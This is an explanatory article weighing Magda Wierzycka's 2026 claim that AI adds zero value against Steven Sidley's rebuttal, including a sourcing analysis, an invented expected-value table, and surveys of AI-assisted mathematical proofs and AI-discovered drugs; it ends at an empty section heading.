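# Magda Wierzycka's claim that AI adds zero value, and the case for and against it

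## What did Magda Wierzycka say about AI, and when?

Magda Wierzycka is the co-founder and chief executive of Sygnia, an asset manager in Cape Town. In March 2026 South African media reported that she had told a conference that artificial intelligence (AI) "adds zero value to the world". Two months earlier, she had returned from the World Economic Forum in Davos wanting somebody to delete the technology or regulate against it, and in June she still said she would delete it if she could. Steven Boykey Sidley, a professor of practice at the University of Johannesburg, replied on the radio that AI had already produced new science, new drugs and better schooling. The dispute is mostly known by the phrase "zero value", a fragment of her remarks at an event that nobody has named. She made a more complicated case in her longer and better documented remarks.

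### Wierzycka, Sygnia and Davos

Wierzycka left Poland with her family in 1982 and reached South Africa in 1983, aged thirteen, after a year in an Austrian refugee camp. She trained as an actuary at the University of Cape Town and worked for several fund managers. In 2006 she led the buyout that became Sygnia, which started with R2 billion of clients' money. By the end of September 2025 the company managed or administered R461.2 billion, according to its *Integrated Report 2025* (2025). Many of its funds are low-cost index trackers, and it also administers retirement funds. Wierzycka owns more than half of the shares, according to Daily Investor's *South Africa’s richest woman is back home*. She moved to London in 2017, fearing for her safety after she had attacked the Gupta family's influence over the South African government, and announced her return in December 2025. Sygnia has a commercial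 interest in this dispute because she has put AI at the centre of its growth plans since late 2022, as Webster reported in Business Day in June 2026.

The World Economic Forum is a Swiss organisation that brings politicians, executives and academics together in Davos each January. The January 2026 meeting was its 56th and Wierzycka's first. In an interview for Ghost Mail's *WEF2026* (2026), Lyndon Subroyen, head of technology at the bank Investec and another newcomer, said about 3,000 people from 149 countries attended, including 65 heads of state and 850 company chairs and chief executives. AI was among the most discussed topics. Davies (2026) reported for Euronews in *AI at Davos 2026* that the speakers on AI included the chief executives of Microsoft, Google's laboratory DeepMind, and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude.

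### What "AI" covers

Artificial intelligence loosely refers to computer systems that do work that would otherwise take human intelligence, and Wierzycka and her critic do not always mean the same systems. Most of her examples involve ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that answers in conversation, and a form of generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code on request. Most chatbots today run on a large language model, a system that has learned to produce text by training on an enormous amount of it. An AI agent carries out a task in many steps with little human direction. For example, it can compare fares and book a trip rather than just explain how to book one.

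The new drugs and new science that Sidley mentions come at least partly from scientific systems that need not hold a conversation, such as those that predict a protein's shape or sift through candidate molecules. Wierzycka's complaints about children and learning do not apply to these systems, but her remedy does, because she wanted to delete "the whole lot". When an interviewer asked her about medicine in June, she spoke of "AI-type analysis" already at work inside medical devices. Her demand is therefore much broader than many of the reasons she gives for it.

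### From Davos to December 2026

Shortly before Davos, her published view of AI was favourable. In her chief executive's report for 2025, which Sygnia approved for publication on 8 December 2025, she conceded that South Africa could not lead the world in AI but thought it could use AI tools to build services for Africa "quickly and cheaply", which she called "an open opportunity". She also named the race for AI dominance, though not the tools themselves, as one of the forces polarising the world.

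Wierzycka says the conversations at Davos changed her mind. She first described them at length to Bronwyn Nielsen of MoneywebTV, "fresh from" the meeting, according to the undated summary in Moneyweb's *Magda Wierzycka’s alarming Davos insights on AI*. The summary mentions children with "AI imaginary friends", a worldwide collapse of empathy, and eight men who are shaping humanity's fate. It is promotional copy, so some of those phrases may be an editor's rather than hers.

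In a February interview, Wierzycka said that AI had been the big topic at Davos "apart from Donald Trump", and that it had left her with a single thought, "a big, giant delete button". She said AI was "not heading in a good direction for humanity". Billionaires.Africa's *South African billionaire Magda Wierzycka despises AI but is launching a fund* quotes the interview without naming the outlet that conducted it. The same month, she announced a venture capital fund for South African AI start-ups, with a formal launch on 23 February (iAfrica, *Sygnia CEO Launches Venture Capital Fund to Keep South African AI Startups*, 2026). While promoting the fund, she told the newspaper Business Times that AI agents would take over "most of the tasks we are used to performing ourselves", according to the newsletter The Banking Brief (2026).

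On 13 March, Le Roux (2026) reported for Eyewitness News, in *Sygnia’s Magda Wierzycka sparks fierce debate after saying AI adds zero value*, that Wierzycka had "recently told a conference" that AI adds zero value. Most of the article covers Sidley's answer.

Much more of her own wording comes from a podcast, Conversations with Lelethu. She recalled walking out of Davos with the words, "Delete it. Someone press a delete button or regulate against it." She went on to say that AI "cannot be allowed and cannot be deployed" and was "out of hand". These quotations appear in an undated Daily Investor article, *Top South African CEO says AI adds zero value to the world*. The article also quotes Sidley's radio reply, so it cannot be much older than mid-March, though the podcast may be. This is the only version in which she mentions regulation as an alternative to deletion, since in February and June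 she spoke only of the button.

When Sygnia presented its half-year results on 8 June, Wierzycka warned about AI again. The next day, Ryk van Niekerk interviewed her for RSG Geldsake, a radio programme about money, and Moneyweb published the full interview as *I wish I could press AI's 'delete' button*. She said that if she could press "a giant delete button on AI as an innovation", she would. She presented this as a standing preference, whereas in February she had described a thought that struck her in Switzerland. She also said that the genie was out of the bottle and that Sygnia was itself embracing AI.

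Wierzycka has continued to embrace AI. On 7 December 2026 the technology site TechCentral published *Magda Wierzycka is rethinking Sygnia with AI, on a Claude subscription*, by its editor, McLeod (2026). The title is a fair description of her position at the end of the year.

### How well the quotations are sourced

The five occasions on which she attacked AI most directly have left very unequal records.

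| When | Occasion | What survives of her words | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| After Davos, undated | MoneywebTV interview | An editor's summary | Moneyweb |
| February 2026 | Interview, outlet unnamed | A few sentences | Billionaires.Africa |
| Reported 13 March 2026 | Conference, unnamed | Six words | Le Roux |
| Undated, probably by mid-March 2026 | Conversations with Lelethu podcast | More than a dozen sentences | Daily Investor |
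| 9 June 2026 | RSG Geldsake radio interview | Full transcript | van Niekerk |

Her famous remark that AI adds zero value is the worst documented of these. Le Roux gives the phrase without the rest of the sentence, and doesn't name or date the conference. Daily Investor uses the same words in its headline and opening line, but as a paraphrase without quotation marks, and all its direct quotations come from the podcast. The news site iAfrica does the same. She doesn't use the word "value" in any of the quoted podcast sentences.

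The conference and the podcast may have been the same event. Le Roux presents Sidley's reply as an answer to the conference remark, while Billionaires.Africa presents it as an answer to her comments about children and lost empathy, which come from the podcast. Either she spoke at a conference and only six words of what she said have been published, or someone described the podcast loosely and others repeated the description.

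Le Roux did, however, put the phrase in quotation marks, and Sygnia reprinted the article on its press page without a correction. The reprint is only mild evidence that Wierzycka does not dispute the phrase, because the company posts press coverage there in bulk, including articles with unflattering headlines. She probably said it, or something very close to it. But with so little context, an argument that depends on the exact force of the word "zero" has almost no support.

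Reports of the podcast differ on one of the harms she attributed to AI. Daily Investor quotes her as naming two consequences of using it, "cognitive dissonance, and you become stupider". Cognitive dissonance is the psychological term for the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, which does not fit her explanation that people stop separating the real world from the computer and get used to "answers just popping up". iAfrica lists "cognitive decline" instead, in paraphrase, and Billionaires.Africa then presented that paraphrase as something she "described". Only "cognitive dissonance" appears as a direct quotation, so it is the better record of her words, but she very likely meant something closer to "cognitive decline", because in June she made the same complaint about homework and called the issue "cognitive development".

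Business Insider's account of Wierzycka's June interview on RSG Geldsake differs from the transcript. *South Africa's richest self-made woman says AI could harm humanity* (Adegboyega, 2026) reports that she argued for backing local entrepreneurs so that South Africa would not be left on the sidelines. In the transcript, she does not mention South African start-ups, and the fund she discusses is a different one, called Attentia. Where the accounts differ, the transcript is more reliable.

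### Her reasons

In the podcast, Wierzycka focused on AI's effect on people's minds, especially children's. She had listened to panels of behavioural psychologists at Davos and came away believing that AI was replacing human relationships in children's lives. She described a chatbot as a best friend who is "available 24/7 and telling you what you want to hear". She also worried that people forget how to work through a problem when "you just type it in and get an answer", and that they lose empathy because they now deal with "a machine that tells you what you want" instead of other people's emotions. She said the effect on users' mental health was significant, but did not say how large it was or which users it affected.

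By June the order had changed, and the first harms she named to van Niekerk were economic: a "massive concentration of wealth and power" among a small number of people, and the loss of entry-level and white-collar jobs. She returned to the concentration of power when he asked about the value of the leading AI companies. She said Anthropic's valuation had risen from $61 billion to $950 billion in a year, and that the investors setting such prices were "the same players playing the same game", who put money into each other and bought services from each other. She said this was where one could see power concentrating. She did not think the valuations were unrealistic, and she expected them to rise further once the companies listed.

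Van Niekerk asked Wierzycka why AI should be different from the printing press, the steam engine and the internet, which he said had all disrupted the world and left it better off. She answered that AI does more than displace workers. She said children who have ChatGPT do their homework risk growing up "blunt, uneducated, and stupid", and that a bullied child can go home to a chatbot that "reinforces everything that you've done" and has less reason to make friends. This is her most direct attempt to explain how AI differs from earlier machines, and it is an argument about chatbots in particular. She also worried about AI agents, or "digital workers", which she said were already making decisions that no human controls. According to van Niekerk, she had also warned about privacy and cybercrime at the previous day's results presentation.

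### No benefits, or more harm than good?

The June interview also contains the clearest evidence that Wierzycka does not think AI useless. She said she would press the button "as much as you can talk about health breakthroughs, scientific breakthroughs" and increases in productivity. That might refer only to other people's claims, but she went on to make several such points herself. She said the models had gone from very poor mathematicians to "brilliant" ones in under four years, and that if AI shortens the research behind a new drug, the price of the drug ought to fall. She also said the power needs of data centres were pushing investment towards renewable energy, which she called a "good development". At Sygnia she was watching "how much faster we can develop software". But in results coverage from the same week, which Sygnia lists on its press page, she said of the firm as a whole that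 "productivity gains are yet to emerge".

"Adds zero value" could mean that AI has no gross value, that is, no real benefits even before subtracting its costs and harms. It could also mean that AI has no net value, because its costs and harms cancel out its benefits. In that case, AI may well help to find drugs and speed up programming, and still leave the world no better.

Her literal words favour the first reading, and Sidley answered them in that sense. Nearly everything else Wierzycka has said favours the second. She saw an opportunity in AI in December 2025 and acknowledged real benefits in June 2026, so it would be odd if she had believed in between that there were none. It is still possible, because the December report predates Davos, and the three months of public criticism between her March remark and the June interview gave her time to refine her position or retreat from it. Van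 Niekerk also introduced her as someone known "for not mincing her words", and a speaker like that may say "zero" at a conference when she means "not enough".

Strictly, even the second reading understates her view. If AI's benefits and harms cancelled out exactly, she would have no reason to want a button that deletes it. She wants the button even though she grants the breakthroughs in medicine and science, which implies that she thinks AI's net value is negative. She took this position on the record in June, whether or not she ever said the six words from March.

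## Who disagreed, and what does the reply prove?

Journalists named only one critic of Wierzycka's remark, Steven Boykey Sidley, and all the published quotations from him seem to come from one radio interview. He answered the phrase "zero value" in March, three months before she told van Niekerk that she would delete AI despite its benefits. His reply is a good answer to the phrase but a much weaker one to her June position.

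### Sidley and the interview

Sidley spent 17 years in Los Angeles, where he developed early video games and then built and sold a computer animation company, according to Blockchain Africa's *Steven Sidley*. He has also been group chief technology officer at the mining company Anglo American and has co-founded several technology companies. At the University of Johannesburg he led a research group on blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, according to the Institute for Future Knowledge's *Steven Sidley*. By November 2026 he was a visiting professor at Rhodes University, according to his Daily Friend author page, *Steven Boykey Sidley*. These profiles mention no research by him on drugs or schools, so he talks about both as a well-read commentator.

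He was not an obvious AI enthusiast. A South African summit in 2025 billed him to speak on utopian and dystopian forecasts under the title "We're all gonna die", according to Daily Maverick's *Ten questions for Manuela Dias de Deus, summit director of AI Empowered*. Around the time of the interview, he published a column about 4,000 jobs lost to AI.

CapeTalk broadcast the interview on Afternoon Drive with John Maytham, under the heading *Syngnia CEO, Magda Wierzycka says that AI adds zero value* (the misspelling is the station's). Le Roux's article appeared early on the morning of 13 March, so Sidley must have spoken by the previous afternoon. Daily Investor and iAfrica credit Sidley's words to 702, CapeTalk's sister station in Johannesburg. Their quotations match Le Roux's so closely that all three outlets were probably reporting the same conversation.

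### What he claimed and what he conceded

Sidley called the claim that AI adds zero value "patently false". He said AI had already discovered new science and new drugs, and had "powered schools" that gave children a better education. He added that there were "too many instances to actually list", but he doesn't name a drug, discovery or school in any of the published quotations.

Sidley conceded that AI's promoters were praising it "beyond its real manifestation", and Daily Investor reported that he included Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, among those who exaggerate its medium-term impact. He accused the doomsayers of exaggerating too, but some of his own warnings were bleak. He told Maytham that programs could now generate videos that nobody can tell from real ones, so people should treat every video they see online as "false until proved otherwise". He said early autonomous weapons,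 which can select and attack targets without a human decision, had already appeared in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran, and that thinking hard about them made him want to curl up in a foetal position at the bottom of his bed.

He also said AI was already displacing translators. He was more hopeful about literature, music and dance, because great works have a "nuanced novelty" that is hard to convey to an AI system during training. Overall, he still thought "the risks of the negative outcomes are worth taking."

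Sidley's list of harms hardly overlaps with Wierzycka's. In the podcast she focused on friendship, empathy and learning, whereas he talked about fake video, weapons and translators. His remark about schools touches on her complaint about learning, but no report mentions him responding to what she said about friendship or empathy, though Maytham may not have asked him.

### Who were the "experts"?

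Several outlets implied that many people had disputed Wierzycka's claim, but each named only Sidley. Daily Investor wrote that "experts" had pushed back, iAfrica wrote that they had done so "firmly", and Adegboyega attributed the criticism to "academics and technology advocates". Le Roux, who reported the story first, accurately referred to "one expert".

No other named critic of her remark has turned up, nor has any named defender of "zero value". Van Niekerk pressed her on her contradictions and on earlier inventions, but he did so as an interviewer.

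Other people at Davos shared some of Wierzycka's worries but didn't go nearly as far. At a public session on 22 January, the author Rachel Botsman warned of "cognitive atrophy" as people hand their thinking over to AI. The physicist Max Tegmark complained that AI companies escape the kind of rules drug companies must follow, according to Digital Watch's *Town Hall* (2026). Neither was talking about Wierzycka, and wanting drug-style rules for AI assumes that some of it will deserve approval. In *Institutions are missing AI’s real potential for drug discovery*, Albergotti (2026) drew nearly the opposite lesson from Davos than she did. He thought the people there were neglecting AI's potential in biology to improve millions of lives.

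### What a counterexample can refute

Sidley made two separate arguments, the first of which is a counterexample. If "adds zero value" means that AI has no gross value, a single real benefit from any use of AI makes the claim false.

The benefit must be one that AI caused. If chemists would have found the same drug in the same month without AI, the drug doesn't count. But even a small benefit is enough. Kelsey Piper, a staff writer at the magazine The Argument, has made the related point that ordinary businesses need no medical breakthrough to do some good, because the world is good partly thanks to many small improvements. An hour saved on a piece of code would count, and Wierzycka herself gave an example of this kind in June, when she described how much faster Sygnia could now develop software. "Zero" is therefore false as a statement about gross value, and would be even if Sidley were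 wrong about the drugs, the science and the schools.

Net value also depends on costs and harms, so a list of benefits can't establish it. If AI had brought benefits worth 100 and costs and harms worth 130, to use invented figures, Sidley could list every benefit and the net value would still be minus 30. The writer who quotes Piper in The Argument makes much the same reservation, that AI companies carry "very different risks" from other businesses.

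It would be unfair to blame Sidley for this. The station put a blunt sentence to him, and he answered the sentence.

### Would a cure for cancer be worth it?

His second argument does concern net value. He said AI will find a cure for cancer, "whether it's next year or the year after or ...", which means between 2027 and 2029. In Daily Investor's version, he called this "almost guaranteed" and then immediately "a certainty". He said that achievement alone would be "worth the money spent".

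The argument weighs a benefit against money alone. It should also count the weapons, fake videos and displaced translators mentioned in the same interview. And it credits AI with the whole value of a cure, but researchers were looking for cures long before ChatGPT and would carry on without it, so AI deserves credit only for making the cure arrive sooner.

An expected-value comparison can take in both points. The expected value of an uncertain outcome is its value multiplied by its probability. On this reckoning, the cure alone justifies AI if:

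probability of the cure × years gained × value of each year > spending + harms

Every figure in the table below is invented. Amounts are in trillions of dollars, and each year with the cure is worth 2.

| Invented case | Probability | Years gained | Expected benefit | Spending | Harms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 10 | 10 | 2 | 4 | +4 |
| Spending doubles | 50% | 10 | 10 | 4 | 4 | +2 |
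| Cure unlikely | 10% | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 | −4 |
| Cure certain | 100% | 10 | 20 | 2 | 4 | +14 |
| Cure certain, little time gained | 100% | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| Cure certain, harms far larger | 100% | 10 | 20 | 2 | 20 | −2 |

Sidley is confident about the probability of a cure, but in the starting case a cure stops paying for AI once that probability falls below 30%. There are reasons to doubt his certainty. The physician-scientist Emilia Javorsky argues that biology's complexity, poor data and bad incentives hold back a cure more than any shortage of intelligence does, according to the Future of Life Institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer*. A pharmaceutical chemist's lesson, retold on the newsletter page of the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, was that "cancer is not one disease". A treatment for one cancer is far more likely than a cure for all of them but worth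 far less, so combining the probability of the first with the value of the second overstates the expected benefit.

But certainty would not settle the question either, as the fifth case shows. In October 2026 Sidley himself wrote in the Daily Friend that AI was speeding up the early search for promising molecules "by orders of magnitude", after which human scientists still had to make them, test them in the laboratory and eventually run trials. Suppose a drug takes ten years, two for the search and eight for everything else. An instant search then saves two years. The gain would be much larger if AI found a drug that chemists would otherwise have missed for decades, so this input could go either way. (The evidence on what AI has contributed to drug discovery so far comes in the next section.)

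If we grant Sidley both his certainty and the full ten years, the expected benefit is 20. Subtracting 2 for spending leaves 18, so only harms above 18 can reverse the result. Their disagreement therefore depends on the size of the harms. Wierzycka also expects breakthroughs in medicine, and no plausible argument about the money would change her mind. Sidley named harms that frighten him but never said how large he thought they were, only that the risks were worth taking.

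The comparison has two limits. It leaves out every benefit of AI except the cure, so a negative result would defeat Sidley's claim that the cure is enough by itself, but AI as a whole might still be worth having. It also treats AI as a single package, though one could in principle give up a chatbot that plays best friend to a lonely child, which does little for cancer research, and keep the research. The promise of a cure is therefore a strong objection to deleting "the whole lot", as Wierzycka wants, but a poor defence of the products she complains about most.

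Getting these inputs right matters a great deal to both sides. *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, from the Center for Humane Technology, describes AI executives' argument that if AI will cure cancer, anyone who slows it down is in effect letting people die. It also introduces Javorsky's reply that the promise may be false and may serve to justify a dangerous race.

### The same test for Wierzycka

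Wierzycka lists AI's harms, but that doesn't show that its net value is negative, just as a list of benefits wouldn't show that it is positive. She came closest to comparing the two in June, when she granted AI's benefits and said she would still press the button, but she gave van Niekerk no reason for thinking the harms were larger. She said, "Unfortunately, it is what it is," and moved on to Sygnia's own plans.

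At the results presentation the day before, she had repeated her warning that AI was letting the heads of eight technology giants shape the world, according to News24's *Wierzycka stresses AI warning as Sygnia rallies on strong first-half results* (2026). This is another harm she did not quantify. The large figures in her June interview are company valuations, which reflect what investors expect to earn and don't measure how much users gain or children lose. In the podcast she called the effect on children "extremely negative", but no report mentions her saying how many children she meant or how long the damage lasts.

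She could repair the argument. If chatbots left a large share of a generation permanently worse at thinking and at caring about other people, the total harm might well exceed the value of many new drugs. To show this, she would need to estimate how many children AI affects, how badly, and how much of the damage would have happened anyway. She could also argue that no medical progress can make up for some losses, such as the loss of empathy. That is a respectable moral position, though people with cancer might disagree, and the reports don't show her taking it.

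Pierson, who carries a high-risk genetic mutation and would benefit if AI cured cancer, is closer to Wierzycka's position than to Sidley's. In *A Cancer Researcher Argues for Slowing AI Development Despite Personal Benefits*, she writes that she thinks the risks of rapid, unregulated development outweigh the possible benefits. She concludes that AI development should slow down, which would delay the benefits without giving them up.

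Deleting AI is harder to justify than that, and harder even than the claim that AI has done more harm than good so far. Deletion wouldn't recover the money already spent or undo past harm, so only future spending, harms and benefits should count. In the fifth case in the table, AI brings a certain cure forward by just two years and the total is minus 2. If the companies have already spent all the money and half the harm is in the past, the remaining benefit is 4 and the remaining harm is 2. Deleting AI in that invented world would therefore be a mistake, even though building it was also a mistake.

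## Has AI discovered new science and new drugs?

Sidley's claim about science was true when he made it in March 2026, and mathematical results from the following autumn suggest it was cautious. Whether his claim about drugs was true depends on what counts as a drug. By March, AI had helped to find molecules that did well in trials, but the American regulator had not approved any of them by mid-November. The best evidence from ordinary medical care is a Swedish trial of breast screening, which neither he nor Wierzycka mentions in any published quotation. Very little evidence supports his near-certainty about a cure for cancer.

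### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does and which other molecules can attach to it. Laboratories can work out the shape by firing X-rays at protein crystals or by photographing frozen samples with an electron microscope, but one protein can take months or years. AlphaFold, a system from Google's DeepMind, predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids.

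AlphaFold starts by comparing the protein with related proteins from other species. If two amino acids tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in only one would spoil the fit. A neural network combines these clues with patterns from structures that laboratories have already solved. It then predicts the position of each part of the chain and gives each prediction a score for its reliability.

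In 2020 DeepMind entered AlphaFold in a contest to predict the shapes of proteins that laboratories had solved but not yet published, so nobody could look up the answers. Many of its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements. By 2022 DeepMind and its partner, the European Bioinformatics Institute, had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, while laboratories had determined roughly 200,000 structures in half a century. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

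Biologists mostly use the predictions to plan experiments and to make sense of blurry images. In 2022, researchers used them to piece together most of the human nuclear pore, the gate through which molecules enter and leave a cell's nucleus. But AlphaFold is unreliable on floppy stretches of a protein, and a protein's shape doesn't show whether blocking it would cure a disease. AlphaFold also depended on decades of expensive laboratory work for its training data. Still, no laboratory could have produced 200 million structures by hand, so AI clearly caused this benefit. AlphaFold alone was enough to make Sidley right about new science in March.

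### How a computer checks a proof

Le Roux reported that Sidley also thought AI was pushing the boundaries of mathematics. In March the evidence for this was still fairly modest, as AI systems had mostly improved known constructions and settled some lesser open problems. Between September and November 2026, AI helped to solve two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

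Mathematicians normally write proofs for other mathematicians, who can fill in the small steps. A computer-checked proof spells out every step in a formal language such as Lean, and a program then checks whether each step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, points out that this is a far stricter test than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing. The check is the same whether a person or an AI wrote the steps.

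People still have to check that the theorem in the computer is the one they wanted, because a correct proof of a slightly different statement would also pass. But they can do this by reading the definitions and the final statement, which are much shorter than the proof.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water move. For a fluid that can't be compressed, they are:

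∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (how thick it is) and f any outside force, such as stirring. The term (u·∇)u describes the fluid carrying its own motion along, which can concentrate the motion in ever smaller regions. The term νΔu describes viscosity smoothing that motion out. The prize problem is to determine whether viscosity always keeps the flow smooth, or whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup.

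On 8 September OpenAI published a proof that blowup can happen under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), and a computer had checked it. The problem's official wording allows such a force in a proof of blowup, so the proof was enough to solve it.

Credit for the idea is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. It also says that the prompts Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model. The agents did an enormous amount of mathematics in less than four days, but it is less clear whether they came up with the approach.

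On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof of blowup with no outside force (f = 0). Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes it as stronger than OpenAI's result. Without a force, the fluid's own motion must produce the infinite speed, so one can't suspect that outside stirring did the hard part. Together with Matei Coiculescu, they proved the same for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity. AI assisted heavily with both proofs, and both have versions that a computer can check, as the mathematician Terence Tao reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026). Two or three people led this work, while OpenAI's proof came from a huge team of agents.

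### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge announced on the same day that, working with Claude, he had also proved the Riemann hypothesis, which the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. This announcement overshadowed his first result.

The hypothesis is about the zeta function. For large enough values of s, this function is the infinite sum 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend it to all complex numbers except 1. The hypothesis is that, apart from well-understood cases at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the function equals zero only where the real part of s is ½.

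This matters because the zeros control how the prime numbers are spread out. Primes thin out as numbers get larger, and a standard formula estimates how many there are up to any number x. If the hypothesis is true, then for every x above 2,657 the estimate is wrong by less than:

(√x × ln x) ÷ 8π

For example, the formula estimates about 78,628 primes up to one million, and the true count is 78,498. The error is 130, and the hypothesis allows at most about 550. The hypothesis also limits the error for numbers so large that no computer will ever count that far.

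Alpöge says he steered the work, starting in an easier setting and then moving to another in which two ideas might combine. He credits Claude with an important suggestion near the end, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). He released about 17 million lines of Lean, which Williams thinks is probably more than people have ever written in that language. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had accepted every step, and two organisations behind Lean and its main library endorsed the proof. The code also proves a more general version of the hypothesis, for a family of related functions.

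The proof still lacks an explanation that people can follow. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but gave up on a text of more than 250,000 pages that he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". So mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, but they don't yet understand why. The proof is less useful to them than a readable one would be. It is still very useful, because many published theorems assume the hypothesis and now hold without that assumption.

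These results are very clear examples of new science. The Riemann hypothesis had been open for 167 years, so it is hard to argue that somebody would have proved it in November 2026 without AI. But the results have not made anybody healthier or richer yet. Aircraft engineers won't have to change their calculations because of a blowup under special conditions. Someone who measures value by the benefit to ordinary people, as Wierzycka seems to, could reasonably give more weight to medicine.

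### From a target to an approved drug

Developing a drug usually starts with a target, most often a protein that contributes to a disease. Chemists look for molecules that attach to the target and change what it does. They then modify the most promising ones until one is strong enough, can be absorbed by the body, and doesn't attach to too many other things. Researchers test this candidate in cells and animals before testing it in people.

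The figures below for the human trials come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as listed in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

| Stage | Main question | People | Time | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% |
| Phase 2 | Does it seem to work? | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
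| Phase 3 | Does it beat the alternative, and is it safe at scale? | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% |

Multiplying the shares gives a drug entering phase 1 only a 6% or 7% chance of making it through phase 3. The whole process can cost $2.6 billion and take up to 15 years, according to Bilodeau's *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (2026).

Drug developers use AI mostly before the first human trial. It can search genetic data and published research for a new drug target, propose molecules that no chemist has made, and predict how a molecule will behave in the body. AlphaFold's predicted protein shapes help with the design when nobody has measured the target's shape. None of this changes how long a patient must take a drug before doctors can tell whether it works.

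Bilodeau reports that the few AI drugs to reach human trials have done better than traditional drugs in phase 1, but that the advantage might not last in later phases. An advantage in phase 1 alone would not help much, because most drugs fail later, when they turn out not to work well enough. If AI raised the phase 1 success rate from 70% to 90% and changed nothing else, the chance of getting through all three phases would rise from a little over 6% to about 8%. Some AI drugs have already failed, including Verge Genomics's treatment for the nerve disease ALS, which never got beyond an early trial.

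### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is the best example of a drug that AI helped discover from the beginning. It is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to identify the protein TNIK as a target, and then generative AI to design a molecule that blocks it. One of the drug's lead investigators says nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before.

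The company went from finding the target to choosing a candidate in about 18 months, according to its discovery paper, *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. This usually takes three to five years, according to the review *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*. The company therefore saved between one and a half and three and a half years, which is substantial, but the whole process can take 15 years.

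After a phase 1 trial in 78 healthy volunteers, Insilico ran a phase 2a trial, a small early test in patients, at 21 sites in China. The 71 patients were randomly assigned to four groups of about equal size: placebo, 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day and 60 mg once a day. They took the pills for 12 weeks while continuing their usual medicines, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*.

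The researchers measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. On average, it rose by 98.4 millilitres in patients who took 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres in those on placebo, a difference of 118.7 millilitres. Patients with this disease normally lose capacity, so any gain is unusual. The *TechBio 3.0* review puts the smallest change that makes a real difference to patients at about 80 millilitres. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that blood levels of several substances linked to scarring also fell in the 60 mg group. Side effects included liver problems, diarrhoea and low potassium, but the researchers did not attribute any serious side effects in the highest-dose group to the drug.

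This result is promising but fragile. Each group had only about 18 people, so a few unusual patients could have shifted the average considerably. Insilico designed the trial mainly to test safety, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that progresses over years. The *Pulmonary Fibrosis* review rightly calls the drug a possible milestone only "if its efficacy is confirmed".

*Nature Medicine* published these results in June 2025, so Sidley could have cited them in March. In September 2026 Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient had received rentosertib in a phase 3 trial. The trial will compare the drug with placebo for a year in about 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres, and the main results are expected around October 2029.

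### Zasocitinib

The drug closest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill for plaque psoriasis, an immune disease that causes scaly patches on the skin. It blocks TYK2, a protein that passes on inflammatory signals. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it, and the Japanese company Takeda now owns it.

In two large phase 3 trials, 69% to 71% of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. HCPLive's *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?* (2026) reports that Takeda's application to the FDA is based on phase 3 results from nearly 3,000 people. A later trial compared zasocitinib with deucravacitinib, an older pill that blocks the same protein. After 16 weeks, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9% on deucravacitinib, according to *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis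 Data* by the trial's principal investigator, Stein Gold (2026). This means one more person gets completely clear skin for every four or five who take zasocitinib instead of deucravacitinib.

This evidence is far stronger than the evidence for rentosertib, but AI's part in the discovery was smaller. Scientists already knew that TYK2 was a good target. Nimbus used machine learning and physics-based simulations to assess more than 13,000 compounds. Its head of research, Peter Tummino, said that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use" for a compound identified in 2020. His reluctance carries some weight because a company would normally welcome that label in 2026.

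The FDA should decide on Takeda's psoriasis drug in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). If the FDA approves it, news outlets will very likely call it the first AI drug, which will be only partly accurate.

### Has a regulator approved a drug discovered with AI?

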